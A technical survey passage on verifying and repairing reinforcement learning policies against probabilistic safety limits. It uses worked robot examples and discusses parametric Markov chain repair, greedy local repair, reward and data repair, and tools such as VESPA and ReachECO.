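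*g* = *w*₁*v*₁² + *w*₂*v*₂² + … + *w*ᵣ*v*ᵣ²

Here the *v*ᵢ are the variables, and the weights *w*ᵢ let the engineer make some changes more expensive than others.

The robot needs only one variable, the probability *q* of pushing on. To express the risk as a formula in *q*, the algorithm removes states one at a time. When it removes a state *s*, it adds the detours through *s* to the transitions between the remaining states:

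*P*′(*a*, *b*) = *P*(*a*, *b*) + *P*(*a*, *s*) · *P*(*s*, *b*) / (1 − *P*(*s*, *s*))

The division accounts for runs that stay in *s* for several steps before leaving. Removing "near obstacle" gives a probability of 0.3 × 0.2*q* / 0.8 = 0.075*q* of going from "free" to "collision". The probability of returning to "free" becomes 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8(1 − *q*) / 0.8 = 0.5 − 0.3*q*. The risk *x* from "free" then satisfies *x* = 0.075*q* + (0.5 − 0.3*q*)*x*, which gives

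*x* = 3*q* / (20 + 12*q*)

This is a *rational function*, meaning a fraction of two polynomials, and a chain with such variables in its transitions is a *parametric Markov chain*. At *q* = 1/2, the formula gives 3/52, the same value as before. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives 3*q* = 1 + 0.6*q*, so *q* = 5/12. The risk rises with *q*, so any lower value would also meet the limit, and 5/12 is the smallest change. It alters the "near obstacle" row as follows:

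| Probability of pushing on | to free | to near obstacle | to goal | to collision | Risk from free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.0577 |
| 5/12 | 0.467 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.0500 |

The smallest repair puts the risk exactly at the limit, which leaves no margin for errors in the model. If pushing on actually leads to a collision with probability 0.22 instead of 0.2, with the extra 0.02 taken from the probability of reaching the goal, the repaired robot's risk is 0.055. Aiming for a risk of 0.045 gives *q* = 0.366, and the same error then raises the risk only to 0.0495.

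With several variables, Bartocci and colleagues hand the formula to a general-purpose solver for nonlinear optimization. The search starts from the unrepaired chain and looks for the best solution nearby, so it can miss a better repair elsewhere. It can also fail to find any repair even when one exists, so if it finds nothing, the engineer has to start again from another point or prove that no repair is possible. Bartocci and colleagues prove this for an example in which the risk is (8*v*² + 2) / (4*v*² + 3). This is never below 2/3, so no value of *v* can meet a lower limit.

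### Changing the policy but not the physics

Repair treats every transition probability alike, so it can produce repairs that nobody can carry out. If each entry in the "near obstacle" row could vary freely, lowering the probability of a collision from 0.1 to 0.087 and raising the probability of reaching the goal by the same amount would bring the overall risk down to 0.05. These changes are smaller than those in the table above, so the solver would return them instead. But whenever this robot pushes on, it is three times as likely to reach the goal as to collide. The new row would need a ratio of 3.6 to 1, which no value of *q* can produce. To achieve it, the engineer would have to move the obstacle or give the robot better brakes.

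Repairing the policy must therefore keep the outcome probabilities of each action fixed and change only how often the policy chooses it. If the chain comes from recorded runs, the engineer needs separate counts for each action to estimate those probabilities. For example, if the robot pushed on in 290 of its 580 visits to "near obstacle" and collided in 58 of the 290, the engineer can estimate the collision probability of pushing on as 0.2 and hold it constant.

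Bartocci and colleagues made the same distinction when they repaired a model of an attack on the internet's address directory. The attacker sends a server fake replies, hoping that one carries the right identification number. The defender can make guessing harder by also choosing the server's port at random, but cannot control how fast the attacker guesses, so they varied only the number of possible ports. To keep the attacker's chance of success below 5%, the server needed 5 ports in the smallest version of the model and 47 in the largest.

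### Repairs that remove an action

Bartocci and colleagues do not let a repair delete or add transitions, so it can make *q* arbitrarily small but not 0. This makes no difference for a limit of 0.05, but it can be decisive for a robot that works indefinitely. Any steady risk eventually leads to a failure, so only removing the action helps in that case.

One reason for the restriction is that deleting transitions changes which states the system can reach, and therefore changes the equations. Češka and colleagues instead give each open part of the model a finite list of options and search through the combinations. Ten decisions with four options each give more than a million combinations, so it is useful that a counterexample can rule out many at once.

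If the engineer can choose the action in every state separately, the model checker can compute the safest policy directly from the MDP without such a search, as it did when it found that always backing off gives the robot a risk of 0. The engineer might still repair the trained policy to keep as much as possible of what it learned about reaching the goal quickly.

### Why exact repair is slow

The rational function for the robot fits on one line, but such functions grow quickly with the number of states and variables. In the study of the internet attack, computing the function took less than a second for 10 states, 47 minutes for 6,625 and almost nine hours for 14,992, all with a single variable. The number of states did not affect the optimization that followed. Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues (2015), in *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, explain that the algorithm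 has to keep simplifying fractions of large polynomials, which restricts it to small models with a few variables.

Repair is harder still when the model contains choices that the policy does not determine, as with the taxi whose fuel gauge is imprecise. The requirement must then hold for the worst choice, which can change with the variables, so one rational function may not cover all cases. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the possible values of the variables into boxes. They use a solver to prove that a whole box meets the requirement or violates it, and they split the undecided boxes. This gives lower and upper bounds on the minimum repair cost. They also tried random search, which is faster but does not show how much lower the cost could be.

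### Repairing one state at a time

The greedy method of Pathak and colleagues avoids the rational function altogether. It works with ordinary numbers and repeats four steps:

1. The model checker computes the risk from every state.
2. If the risk from the starting state is within the limit, the method stops.
3. Otherwise, it looks for a state where it can move probability from more dangerous next states to safer ones. If there is none, it stops without meeting the limit.
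4. It makes this change, called a *local repair*, and returns to the first step.

For the four-state robot, the only candidate is "near obstacle". Suppose each local repair lowers *q* by 0.05. The risk falls from 0.0577 to 0.0531 and then to 0.0484, and the method stops at *q* = 0.40. This changes the policy slightly more than the exact solution, *q* = 5/12, would, because the steps have a fixed size.

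To choose a state to repair in a large chain, the program follows the most likely path from the start to an unsafe state and looks for a state it can repair. If there is none, it tries the next most likely path. It gives priority to states near the end of the path because, if it repaired an early state first, a later repair could change which of that state's successors is safest and undo the first repair.

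The method can also favor small changes by picking, among the possible repairs of a state, the one that minimizes the sum of the absolute differences between the variables' new and original values. But it chooses which state to repair without considering the size of the change, so the final repair may not be the smallest possible.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Pathak and colleagues define a local repair as a change to the transition probabilities of one or more states that meets two conditions. The new probabilities must be valid and keep the same set of possible transitions. In each state whose probabilities change, the average risk of the next states, calculated with the old risks, must fall. The *soundness* theorem guarantees that such a repair lowers the true risk from at least one state and raises it from none.

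The proof starts with a system that uses the new probabilities for one step and the old ones afterwards. By definition, its risk is lower in the repaired states and unchanged elsewhere. If the system uses the new probabilities for two steps, the risk again cannot rise, because each state's risk is an average over next states, none of which has become more dangerous. Adding more steps in this way leads to a system that always uses the new probabilities. When *q* falls from 1/2 to 5/12, using the new value once lowers the risk near the obstacle from 0.154 to 0.141, and using it always lowers the risk to 0.133.

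The program can repair twenty states at once using the same list of risks, and the theorem still applies to the combined change. This saves nineteen runs of the model checker, but the change may overshoot the limit by a wide margin.

According to the *completeness* theorem of Pathak and colleagues, once no local repair remains, the risk from the starting state is the lowest possible, given the allowed ranges of the variables and the fixed set of transitions. This is correct if each variable affects only one state. In that case, if the method runs out of local repairs and the risk is still above the limit, no other allowed values would have met the limit.

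The theorem is also meant to ensure that the method ends. Pathak and colleagues argue that in any endless sequence of local repairs, the amounts of probability moved must shrink toward zero. If every repair moved at least a fixed minimum, or as much as the variables' ranges allowed, the sequence would have to stop.

As stated, the claim about shrinking amounts is wrong. A hallway might lead to two rooms with almost the same risk. A tiny repair makes the left room safer, so the robot shifts 0.1 of probability to it. An even smaller repair then makes the right room safer, and the robot shifts 0.1 back. The repairs in the rooms can keep shrinking forever while those in the hallway stay at 0.1. A minimum size for every repair rules out this example, because each room can then improve only a limited number of times. In practice, a time limit also solves the problem, since every local repair before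 it has made the policy safer.

### Results on a simulated grid

Pathak and colleagues tested the method on a robot that must cross a square grid without entering certain fatal states. The aim was to reduce the probability of ending in a fatal state to 0.001, within a time limit of 45 minutes. The time in this table covers model checking and the choice of states, since the repairs themselves took a few thousandths of a second:

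| States | Repairs per check | Risk before | Risk after | Checks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,305 | 1 | 0.159 | 0.001 | 77 | 2 s |
| 16,385 | 1 | 0.150 | 0.001 | 80 | 24 s |
| 65,537 | 1 | 0.130 | below 0.001 | 111 | 193 s |
| 262,145 | 1 | 0.168 | 0.101 | 60 | over 45 min |
| 262,145 | 20 | 0.168 | below 0.001 | 11 | 167 s |
| 1,048,577 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.104 | 3 | over 45 min |
| 1,048,577 | 100 | 0.105 | 0.036 | 3 | 407 s |

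The number of repairs grew much more slowly than the grid. The smallest grid needed 77 repairs, at most one for every 30 states, and a grid 28 times larger needed 111. Most of the danger apparently came from a small number of decisions, and greedy methods do well in that situation.

Checking after every repair was too slow for the grid with 262,145 states, but checking after every 20 repairs solved the problem in under three minutes. Repair failed on the largest grid, where the risk was still 36 times the target after about 300 repairs. Pathak and colleagues note that this run ended within the time limit, but they do not explain why it stopped. They also do not report how often the repaired robots reached their goal, so the repairs that lowered the risk could also have made the robots succeed much less often.

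These sizes are still impressive compared with exact repair, which reportedly failed immediately even on very small versions of the task. The comparison slightly favors the greedy method, because exact repair also looks for the smallest change.

### From learning to repair in robots

The grid study was part of a longer effort, centered on Genoa, to let robots learn a task, check the resulting policy and repair it automatically. As part of the same effort, Pathak, Metta and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to defend a goal in air hockey in *Verification of Agents learning through Reinforcement*. The learning algorithm kept a table of *Q-values*, which estimate the future reward of each action in each state. The policy multiplied these values by a constant κ and turned them into probabilities with softmax. A larger κ makes the policy favor the action with the highest Q-value more strongly.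 The team built a Markov chain from the state transitions they observed in the simulator, then used two model checkers, PRISM and MRMC, to compute the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

To repair the policy, the program used a tool called COMICS to generate a counterexample, then adjusted the Q-values along the counterexample's runs, treating states as worse the closer they were to an unsafe one. It lowered the limit to its final value in small steps, repairing the policy at each step until COMICS found no more counterexamples. If the four-state robot used this kind of policy, equal Q-values would give *q* = 1/2. To reach *q* = 5/12, the Q-value of pushing on would have to be lower than that of backing off by ln(7/5)/κ, or about 0.34/κ.

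The team expected that such changes could spoil what the arm had learned about defending the goal, but found that they need not. However, they built their chain from runs of the unrepaired policy, so the new risk is a prediction until someone measures it in new runs.

*Ensuring safety of policies learned by reinforcement* (2013) applies the same approach to iCub, a humanoid robot that had to reach for objects close to obstacles. The robot learned in a simulator because trial and error near obstacles could have damaged the real one. Model checkers then identified unsafe behavior in the finished policy, and an automatic procedure corrected it. The study reports that this approach was highly effective in bounding the probability of unsafe behavior.

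Safety can also be put into the reward, so that the policy is trained for several goals at once. *Is verification a requisite for safe adaptive robots?* (2014) argues that this does not ensure safe behavior everywhere, and that the alternatives in reinforcement learning produce deterministic policies, which are less flexible or effective in practice. Repair keeps the policy stochastic and adds a check, but the check works only for a limited state space.

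The case for automatic repair is strongest where no expert is available. *A Case for Robust AI in Robotics* (Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella, 2015) describes a robot that experts train at the factory and a customer later adjusts at home. If the policy fails its check at the factory, the experts can change the reward and train again. At home, the robot watches the user, learns a new policy in simulation and checks it. If the check fails, the robot repairs the policy and checks it again. If the repaired policy also fails, the robot resets itself.

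*Testing a learn-verify-repair approach for safe human-robot interaction* (2015) examined whether model checking could confirm that the robot had a negligible probability of hitting a person, and whether greedy repair could correct a policy that a user's adjustments had made unsafe. It used the factory-to-home scenario, which it describes as more realistic than the group's relatively simple and confined earlier test cases.

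Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella (2016) also compared the tools COMICS, MRMC and PRISM on navigation, manipulation and reaching tasks with real and simulated robots, in *Evaluating probabilistic model checking tools for verification of robot control policies*. In 2018, the Genoa researchers classified the kinds of repair and compared them on an artificial task whose size and difficulty they could vary. They found their own method more effective than comparable ones. A generated task makes such comparisons fair and repeatable, but it does not show which repair would work best on a physical robot.

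A 2016 study of a small humanoid robot that learns to stand up went further by repeating the repair as new data came in. Vuotto's *Bioloid Standup* documents the software. Learning started from a scripted sequence of movements, and the model contained only states close to that sequence. An attempt ended when the robot stood up, fell, hit itself or strayed too far from the known states. The repair program treated every ending except standing up as unsafe.

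Counting "too far" as a failure is sensible because a repair could otherwise make the policy look safer by sending the robot into positions for which the chain has no data. To deal with outdated data, the monitoring program recomputes the probability of failure after each round of attempts with the repaired policy, then repairs the policy again. In 2018, Parag Khanna and Suman Ghosh extended the software to simulate broken motors, faulty sensors and actions that make the robot hit itself. A chain estimated before such a fault would be wrong afterwards, but the program may correct it through continued updates.

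### Why the guarantees do not carry over to neural networks

All these repairs change the action probabilities in one state without affecting those in any other state. This is easy when the policy is a table with a row for each state. But a neural network computes every action probability from the same weights, so changing a weight to make the robot more careful near an obstacle also changes what it does elsewhere.

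The greedy method can stop too early when states share a variable. Suppose a robot reaches junction A in 90% of runs and junction B in the other 10%. A left turn causes a crash at A, and a right turn causes one at B. A single variable θ, between 0.1 and 0.9, is the probability of turning left at both junctions. At θ = 0.5, the overall risk is 0.5. Lowering θ to 0.1 would reduce it to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. But this change makes B more dangerous, and a local repair has to make every changed state safer. Raising θ makes A more dangerous, so it is not a local repair either. The greedy method therefore stops at once with a risk of 0.5, although 0.18 is possible.

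Pathak and colleagues state their completeness theorem for all parametric Markov chains, including those in which several states share a variable. The two junctions are a counterexample to that general version. The soundness theorem still holds, because any change that makes every affected state safer is an improvement. But when states share a variable, there may be no such change.

Their own tests with shared variables gave mixed results. They worsened one setting in a model of an anonymous messaging protocol, then tried to repair the model to its original level of risk. In all six versions, the repaired risk came close to that level but stayed above it, reaching 0.416 instead of 0.332 in the worst case. The repair succeeded in all six versions of a model of unreliable computer hardware. These models have only one or two shared variables, whereas even a small network has thousands of weights.

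Exact repair can handle the two junctions because it works with the overall risk, 0.1 + 0.8θ, and allows one junction to get worse. But it requires the risk to be a rational function of the variables. Softmax networks compute their action probabilities with exponentials, so the risk is not a rational function of their weights. Even if it were, computing the function for thousands of variables would be far too slow.

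The engineer can still repair the chain as if each state were separate and treat the result as a target. One option is to leave the network unchanged and add a table that overrides its action probabilities in the repaired states. The guarantee then holds for the network and table together, provided the robot can always tell which state it is in. The other option is to retrain the network or edit its weights, then build a new chain and recompute the risk from it.

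## Retraining the policy or editing its weights

Retraining a network or editing its weights can change its action in any state, so the engineer has to check the new network from the beginning. The methods range from changing the training data to changing single weights. Some use a checker that computes a probability, while others use one that only determines whether a failure is possible.

### Learning again from different data or rewards

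A policy can be unsafe because it learned from bad data or a badly chosen reward. Ghosh, Jha and colleagues (2018) treat both as repair problems in *Model, Data and Reward Repair*, and call their approach Trusted Machine Learning. Their procedure learns an MDP from data and checks it against the requirement. If the check fails, the procedure adjusts the transition probabilities or the reward. If that doesn't help, it removes some of the data and learns the MDP again.

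*Data repair* assigns each type of record a variable for the share of records to keep. The estimated transition probabilities are rational functions of these variables, and a solver looks for the solution that removes the least data. Ghosh and colleagues tried this on a wireless network whose nodes pass messages to one another, with a limit on the average number of attempts needed to deliver a message. Lowering the probabilities that nodes ignore a message by 0.04 to 0.045 was enough to meet a limit of 40. No such adjustment worked for a limit of 19, but data repair found a solution.

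In the original data, 40% of the forwarding attempts succeeded. The repair is 100,000 times as likely to keep a successful attempt as a failed one, which raises the estimated success rate to almost 100%. Unless the discarded records were wrong, the real network still loses as many messages as before. Similarly, deleting 10 of the 58 collisions from the four-state robot's log would lower its estimated collision risk from 0.058 to 0.049 without making real collisions less frequent.

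Data repair makes sense if a faulty sensor produced the deleted records. It also makes sense if the policy learns by imitating the records, because deleting bad examples then changes its behavior. In either case, only new runs can show whether the risk has fallen.

*Reward repair* changes the reward so that the best policy under the new reward is safe. In an example by Ghosh and colleagues, a car has to overtake a van. The reward, learned from an expert's driving, is a weighted sum of three features: the lane, the distance to the nearest unsafe state, and whether the car has reached its target. Under this reward, the best policy drives straight on when the car is directly behind the van. The repair searches for the smallest change in the weights that makes changing lanes more valuable than driving on in that state. It raises the weight on distance from 0.29 to 0.39, and the new policy changes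 lanes there.

This constraint concerns one action in one state, so it does not bound the probability of a collision. It may also have been unnecessary, because both the old and the new policy change lanes in the car's first state. If lane changes always succeed, the car never gets directly behind the van, which a check of the induced Markov chain would have shown.

In *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, Zhou and Li (2017) also learn reward weights from an expert, but they check every resulting policy with a probabilistic model checker. In their example, an agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid, and 20% of its moves go in a random direction. The program learned from 10,000 demonstrations, none of which entered an unsafe cell, so it learned where the goal was but not which cells to avoid. Its policy entered an unsafe cell within 64 steps with probability 82.6%, compared with 24.6% for the expert's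 policy.

When a policy exceeds the limit, the model checker returns a counterexample. The program then looks for the reward weights ω that make the smallest value of this expression as large as possible:

ω · [ *k*(μ_E − μ_π) + (1 − *k*)(μ_π′ − μ_c) ]

Each μ is a list of average feature values: μ_E for the expert, μ_π and μ_π′ for policies that have already passed the check, and μ_c for a counterexample. The first difference rewards imitating the expert, the second rewards staying away from the unsafe runs, and *k* sets the balance between them. With a limit of 20%, the final policy's risk was 19.0%. With a limit of 5%, it was 4.2%, far below the expert's.

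These are true probability bounds, but they require a known MDP that is small enough to check. Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, instead estimate the MDP from the agent's runs. They group the visited states into boxes and count the moves between them. If the estimated risk exceeds the limit, their program extracts a small part of the MDP that is enough to exceed it, and the agent trains in that part as a simulator. Each simulated move reuses a recorded one, and the agent receives a penalty for reaching an unsafe state.

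The method reduced safety violations during learning by an average of 40.3% compared with two standard algorithms. These violations occurred while the agent was still exploring, so the figure gives no bound for the finished policy. The estimated MDP is also a poor basis for such a bound because it treats unvisited states as safe.

### Repair with a safety critic

*Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) puts counterexamples into the training objective. It gives each state a number that is negative only if the state is unsafe. The *safety value* of a starting state is the lowest number on the run from that state. For a robot that must stay at least 1 meter from an obstacle, the number could be the distance in meters minus 1. If the robot's distances during a run are 2.5, 1.4, 0.8 and 1.9 meters, the safety value is 0.8 −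 1 = −0.2, so the starting state is a counterexample.

Computing safety values during training would mean simulating whole runs after every small change to the weights. The calculation that determines how to adjust the weights also becomes unstable when the same network acts many times in a row. A second network, the *safety critic*, therefore learns to predict the safety value. The repair works as follows:

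1. A verifier looks for starting states from which the policy fails.
2. The program trains the critic until it predicts a negative value for every known counterexample.
3. It trains the policy to earn as much reward as possible while the critic's prediction for each counterexample is at least 0.
4. It simulates the counterexamples. If any of them still fails, it returns to step 2, and otherwise to step 1.

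The procedure ends when the verifier finds no more counterexamples, so the final policy is safe if the verifier detects every unsafe policy. An inaccurate critic can slow the procedure but can't cause a false guarantee, because the guarantee depends only on the verifier.

However, the procedure may never end. While the critic learns about the failures of a new policy, it can forget those of the old one, and training can then bring the old policy back. Boetius and Leue suggest keeping the earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training data, which addresses this loop but does not guarantee in general that the procedure ends. They have not yet tested it in experiments. The method also assumes that each action has only one possible result, so each starting state is either safe or unsafe, with no probability of failure between 0 and 1.

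### Training from the states that lead to failure

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) repairs a policy mainly by changing where its training episodes start. The policies are decision trees, which choose an action through a series of tests that each compare one variable with a threshold, such as whether a pole's angle is above 0.05. Each action therefore applies to boxes of states whose edges are known exactly.

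The verifier begins with a box that contains all starting states. It cuts the box along the tree's thresholds, whereas MOSAIC, the method described earlier for neural networks, has to find such cuts by repeatedly halving boxes. The verifier then uses interval arithmetic to compute where each piece goes, and repeats the process for up to 200 steps. If no box leaves the safe region, the verifier has proved the policy safe for 200 steps. Otherwise it returns the number of steps it could prove and the part of the box that lies outside the safe region.

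By then it is too late to prevent the failure, so VESPA works backwards from the unsafe part. The verifier has recorded the actions that led to each box. VESPA undoes them one by one and computes the box where each step began. For example, if the last action moved a pole from 0.19 to 0.21 radians, undoing it gives 0.19. For CartPole, the pole-balancing task, VESPA goes back 10 steps. For MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill, it goes back all 200, because the first few actions can determine whether the car arrives in time.

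The tree then trains on a mixture of starting states:

*D* = (1 − *p*) · *D*₀ + *p* · *U*

*D*₀ is the usual distribution of starting states. *U* first picks one of the regions found by backtracking, each with equal probability, and then a random state inside it. König and colleagues set *p* to 0.5, so half of the episodes start from *U*. With ten regions, each would supply 5% of the episodes, even if ordinary training would almost never visit it. The other half start from *D*₀, which keeps the policy from getting worse at ordinary starts. After each round of training, the verifier checks the whole tree again from the original starting states. On CartPole, VESPA keeps the new tree only if the verifier can prove at least as many safe steps as before.

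On CartPole, the average number of proved steps across 48 runs rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The second figure is a lower bound because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the runs. It did not prove all 200 steps in any run. The average return fell from 496 to 423 out of 500, perhaps because the retraining episodes ended at step 200 while the return is measured over 500 steps.

The results on MountainCar were better. None of the 12 original trees reached the top within 200 steps from every starting position. After retraining, the verifier proved in 53 of 60 runs that the car always does. Nothing in MountainCar is dangerous, so "safe" here means that the car always completes its task.

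König and colleagues also ran the same loop with ordinary starting states only. It reached at least 85.2 proved steps on CartPole and succeeded in 46 of 60 runs on MountainCar. Much of the improvement therefore came from training longer and keeping only versions that passed the verifier's comparison. Backtracking mainly saved time. On CartPole, the loop with backtracking took two rounds to reach a level that took ten rounds without it.

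The study also gives good evidence that a high return does not imply safety. König and colleagues verified six CartPole trees with returns of at least 490. The reward directly measures safety, since it gives one point for every step before a failure. Even so, the verifier could not prove any of the trees safe for 200 steps, and could prove one safe for only 27. One of the trees failed within 200 steps from 12 of 100 million random starting states, so a thousand test runs would almost certainly have missed the problem.

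As with MOSAIC, an unsafe verdict can be a false alarm. In a separate test on MountainCar, 98.6% of the starting regions without a proof contained a real run that missed the goal, so few of them could have been false alarms. On CartPole, König and colleagues split some of the starting regions that led to a first violation into 16 parts each. The verifier could then prove more steps in 16 of 21 cases, so the looseness of the boxes limits some of the proofs.

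### Changing the action in individual cells

VESPA's training can still change the tree's behavior far from the failure. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with ReachECO, a method that changes the action only in selected regions. It works with controllers that divide the state space into a fixed grid of cells and take the same action throughout each cell. The tests used *differentiable weightless controllers*, which learn by gradient descent, as ordinary neural networks do, but can be converted exactly into digital circuits.

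ReachECO computes the reachable boxes step by step, including the states the system passes through between two decisions. If a box leads to a failure, ReachECO searches for another action that avoids it. If there is none, it goes back one step and searches there for an action that keeps the system safe for one step longer.

Suppose a car is 6 meters from a wall and moves 3 meters per step. Braking lowers the speed by 1 meter per step before the car moves. The original controller never brakes, so the car is 3 meters from the wall after one step and hits it after two. ReachECO first tries braking at 3 meters. This leaves the car 1 meter away at a speed of 2, and it hits the wall on the next step even if it brakes again. ReachECO therefore goes back to 6 meters. Braking there leaves the car 4 meters away at a speed of 2, so it can still stop in time.

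ReachECO adds states such as "3 meters away at a speed of 3" to a *losing set* of states from which failure is unavoidable, so later searches don't have to re-examine them. In one group of cruise control tests, building up this set reduced the average time from 163 to 29 seconds.

Each successful search produces a *constraint*, a record of all the safe actions it found and the boxes they lead to. Different constraints may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for one action per cell that satisfies all the constraints, preferably close to the original action. If none exists, ReachECO goes further back in time for some of the constraints. Once the solver succeeds, ReachECO rechecks the controller from the earliest step the change could affect, because a new action leads to new states.

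Kresse and colleagues prove three theorems about this procedure:

- Soundness: if ReachECO returns a controller, no run from the starting region reaches an unsafe state within the checked number of steps. If the reachable boxes at some step all lie inside those of the step before, the guarantee holds for unlimited time.
- Termination: ReachECO always ends, either with a controller or with the answer "unknown".
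- Completeness: if some choice of actions for the cells would pass the check, a version of ReachECO that tries every action finds a choice that passes.

The termination proof relies on each failure producing a constraint that rules out the current controller. There are only finitely many controllers because there are finitely many cells and actions. ReachECO sometimes discards a constraint to resolve a conflict, but it always replaces it with one that begins at the first step, and it never discards those. It therefore cannot cycle through the same controllers forever.

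The second and third theorems also assume that the solver finds a solution whenever there is one. Completeness is also limited because the verifier, using boxes, may be unable to prove that a safe controller is safe. Trying every action takes too long, so the tests used a short list of actions. If the list contains only full braking, for example, ReachECO can miss a solution that requires steering.

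Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on three tasks:

| Task | Controllers | Before repair | What changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 | 12% to 33% of test runs ended in a collision | the action in about 8% of states | about 2 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 3 | one controller broke the speed limit in 24% of test runs | 0, 5 and 3,309 cells | 15 to 65 min |
| Steering around two obstacles | 1 | no failures in 1,000 test runs | 39 cells | 42 s |

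All nine repaired controllers passed the check. For cruise control, the proof covers unlimited time, and the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 because collisions had carried a large penalty. The figures in the table are for runs in which ReachECO started with the set of states from which braking could still prevent a collision. Without this set, the repair took about 19 seconds and changed the action in about 13% of states. When Kresse and colleagues instead retrained the same kind of controller on the failures, the action changed in about 97%.

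For docking, even the 3,309 changed cells are less than 0.001% of all cells. The proof had to cover more than 850 steps, and no tool in a 2025 competition could verify all of a smaller starting region for a similar task. The repaired steering controller also has a proof that the original lacked, but this result is harder to interpret because the 39 changes may have removed either real but very rare failures or only false alarms caused by loose boxes.

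ReachECO needs exact equations for the system's motion and a controller whose output is constant within each cell. An ordinary neural network's output can vary within a cell, so the engineer would first have to train a controller of the right kind, or copy the network into one and check how much of the network's behavior the copy loses. All three tasks have at most four state variables.

### Having a language model edit the weights

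A language model can also rewrite a network's weights directly. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), researchers at MIT introduced the term *weight-space programming* for this in November 2026. Later that month, Gross combined the technique with COOL-MC and Storm to give the language model a computed probability as feedback.

The method works because small networks can express rules exactly. Many networks use units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, a function called relu. For a whole-number variable such as a taxi's fuel level, two such units can test whether the level is at least 4:

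relu(fuel − 3) − relu(fuel − 4)

This test gives 1 if the fuel level is 4 or more and 0 if it is lower. Another unit can combine several such tests, and a large weight then connects the result to an action. To change the threshold from 4 to 5, the language model has to change only two numbers.

In Gross's study, the language model first writes a complete network from the PRISM model and the requirement. In an optional second step, Storm computes the optimal actions, and the language model edits the weights using states where its network chooses a suboptimal action. COOL-MC and Storm then compute the probability that the policy meets the requirement. If it is too low, the language model receives that probability, the limit, the network's actions in up to 200 reachable states, and one simulated run. The feedback doesn't identify which decisions are at fault. Storm checks the whole chain again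 after each edit, for up to five rounds.

Every network this process produces has a computed probability, but that probability is not guaranteed to meet the limit. In the main safety test, a taxi had to complete two jobs and never carry a passenger while it had less than 4 units of fuel. All six runs produced a network that does this with probability 1, and five of them did so with the first version.

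One run shows why checking after every change matters. The first network met the requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states, because its mistakes were all in states that did not affect the result. The second step raised the share of optimal actions to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. A few wrong actions on the route the taxi actually takes are enough to cause such a drop. One round of feedback from Storm brought the probability back to 1. Storm was first run after the second step, and running it earlier would have avoided the damage by showing that the first network needed no repair.

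This was the only one of the study's 24 runs in which feedback from Storm led to a repair. It shows that such a repair is possible, but it is little evidence of how often one would work. The networks were also small, with at most two layers of 32 units.

A language model had written all of these networks. Gross proposes repairing policies trained by reinforcement learning as a future use, but this will probably be harder. During a repair, the language model is given its own earlier notes on what each unit does, and a trained network has no such notes. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) describes written networks as programs in network form. In 21 written networks for language tasks, 99% of the weights were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. An edit to a trained network is much more likely to have side effects.

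*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested current language models on 42 tasks in reading, fixing and writing weights. The best models could read small networks and write working control policies without running them, but they could not reliably tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. If the full MDP is small enough, the engineer can first rule out impossible requirements by computing the best probability any policy could achieve.

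### From yes-or-no verdicts to probability bounds

VESPA and ReachECO check whether any run in the model can fail, but they don't compute how likely failure is. They therefore treat a policy that fails from 12 of 100 million starting states the same as one that fails from half of them. If those starting states are equally likely, the CartPole tree with 12 failures has a failure probability of about 0.0000001, which is well below a limit of one in a million, but it still fails a check that allows no failures.

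König and colleagues argue that any probabilistic guarantee is insufficient where safety is critical. This is reasonable when a policy can avoid every failure. But if a car's brakes can fail at random, every policy may carry some risk, and a yes-or-no check would then reject them all. A probability limit can still distinguish policies that keep a safe distance from those that don't.

To give such a bound, both methods would need an environment model that includes probabilities, such as the chance that an action runs twice. The verifier would have to combine these probabilities with the boxes to compute an upper bound on the risk, as MOSAIC does. Its counterexamples would have to be sets of boxes whose combined risk exceeds the allowed limit, instead of single unsafe boxes.

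VESPA could then choose its starting regions according to how much each adds to the total risk. If it chose them all equally often, it might use half of its training on failures that hardly ever happen. It would keep a new tree only if the upper limit on the risk had fallen.

ReachECO would need a larger change, because its constraints require actions that avoid failure with certainty. Suppose a robot passes through two narrow gaps and has a 3% chance of a collision in each. Its total risk is 1 − 0.97² = 5.9%. Lowering the risk in either gap to 2% reduces the total to 4.9%, which meets a limit of 5%. Neither gap has to be perfectly safe, and the acceptable risk in one depends on the risk in the other. The solver would therefore have to divide the total allowed risk among the cells.

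Part of the termination argument would still apply, because each failed check would rule out at least one of finitely many controllers. Ruling them out one at a time could take far too long, but the critical subsystems that Češka and colleagues use would help by ruling out many at once.

Some of the parts already exist. Kresse and colleagues note that Yang and colleagues' work on abstract training extends the verification of such cell-based controllers to probabilities. Zhou and Li's loop shows that retraining can work with a probability limit when the MDP is known and small.

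No method in this section combines these parts for a neural network with continuous states. For now, an engineer could use ReachECO to remove the failures that occur even without faults, then add random faults to the model and compute the remaining risk with a separate probabilistic check.

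## Measuring and limiting what a repair costs in performance

A repaired policy can meet its risk limit but become so slow, or reach its goal so rarely, that it is of little use. Some of this loss in performance may be unavoidable, and the rest comes from a poor choice of repair. If the engineer knows the full MDP, a model checker can calculate how much of the loss is unavoidable.

### What safety costs the four-state robot

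Let *T* be the average number of steps in a run that starts in "free", and *N* the average number still to come from "near obstacle". Each step adds 1, so the equations resemble those for the collision probability:

*T* = 1 + 0.2*T* + 0.3*N*

*N* = 1 + 0.2*N* + 0.8(1 − *q*)*T*

The solution is *T* = 1.375 / (0.5 + 0.3*q*), where *q* is again the probability of pushing on.

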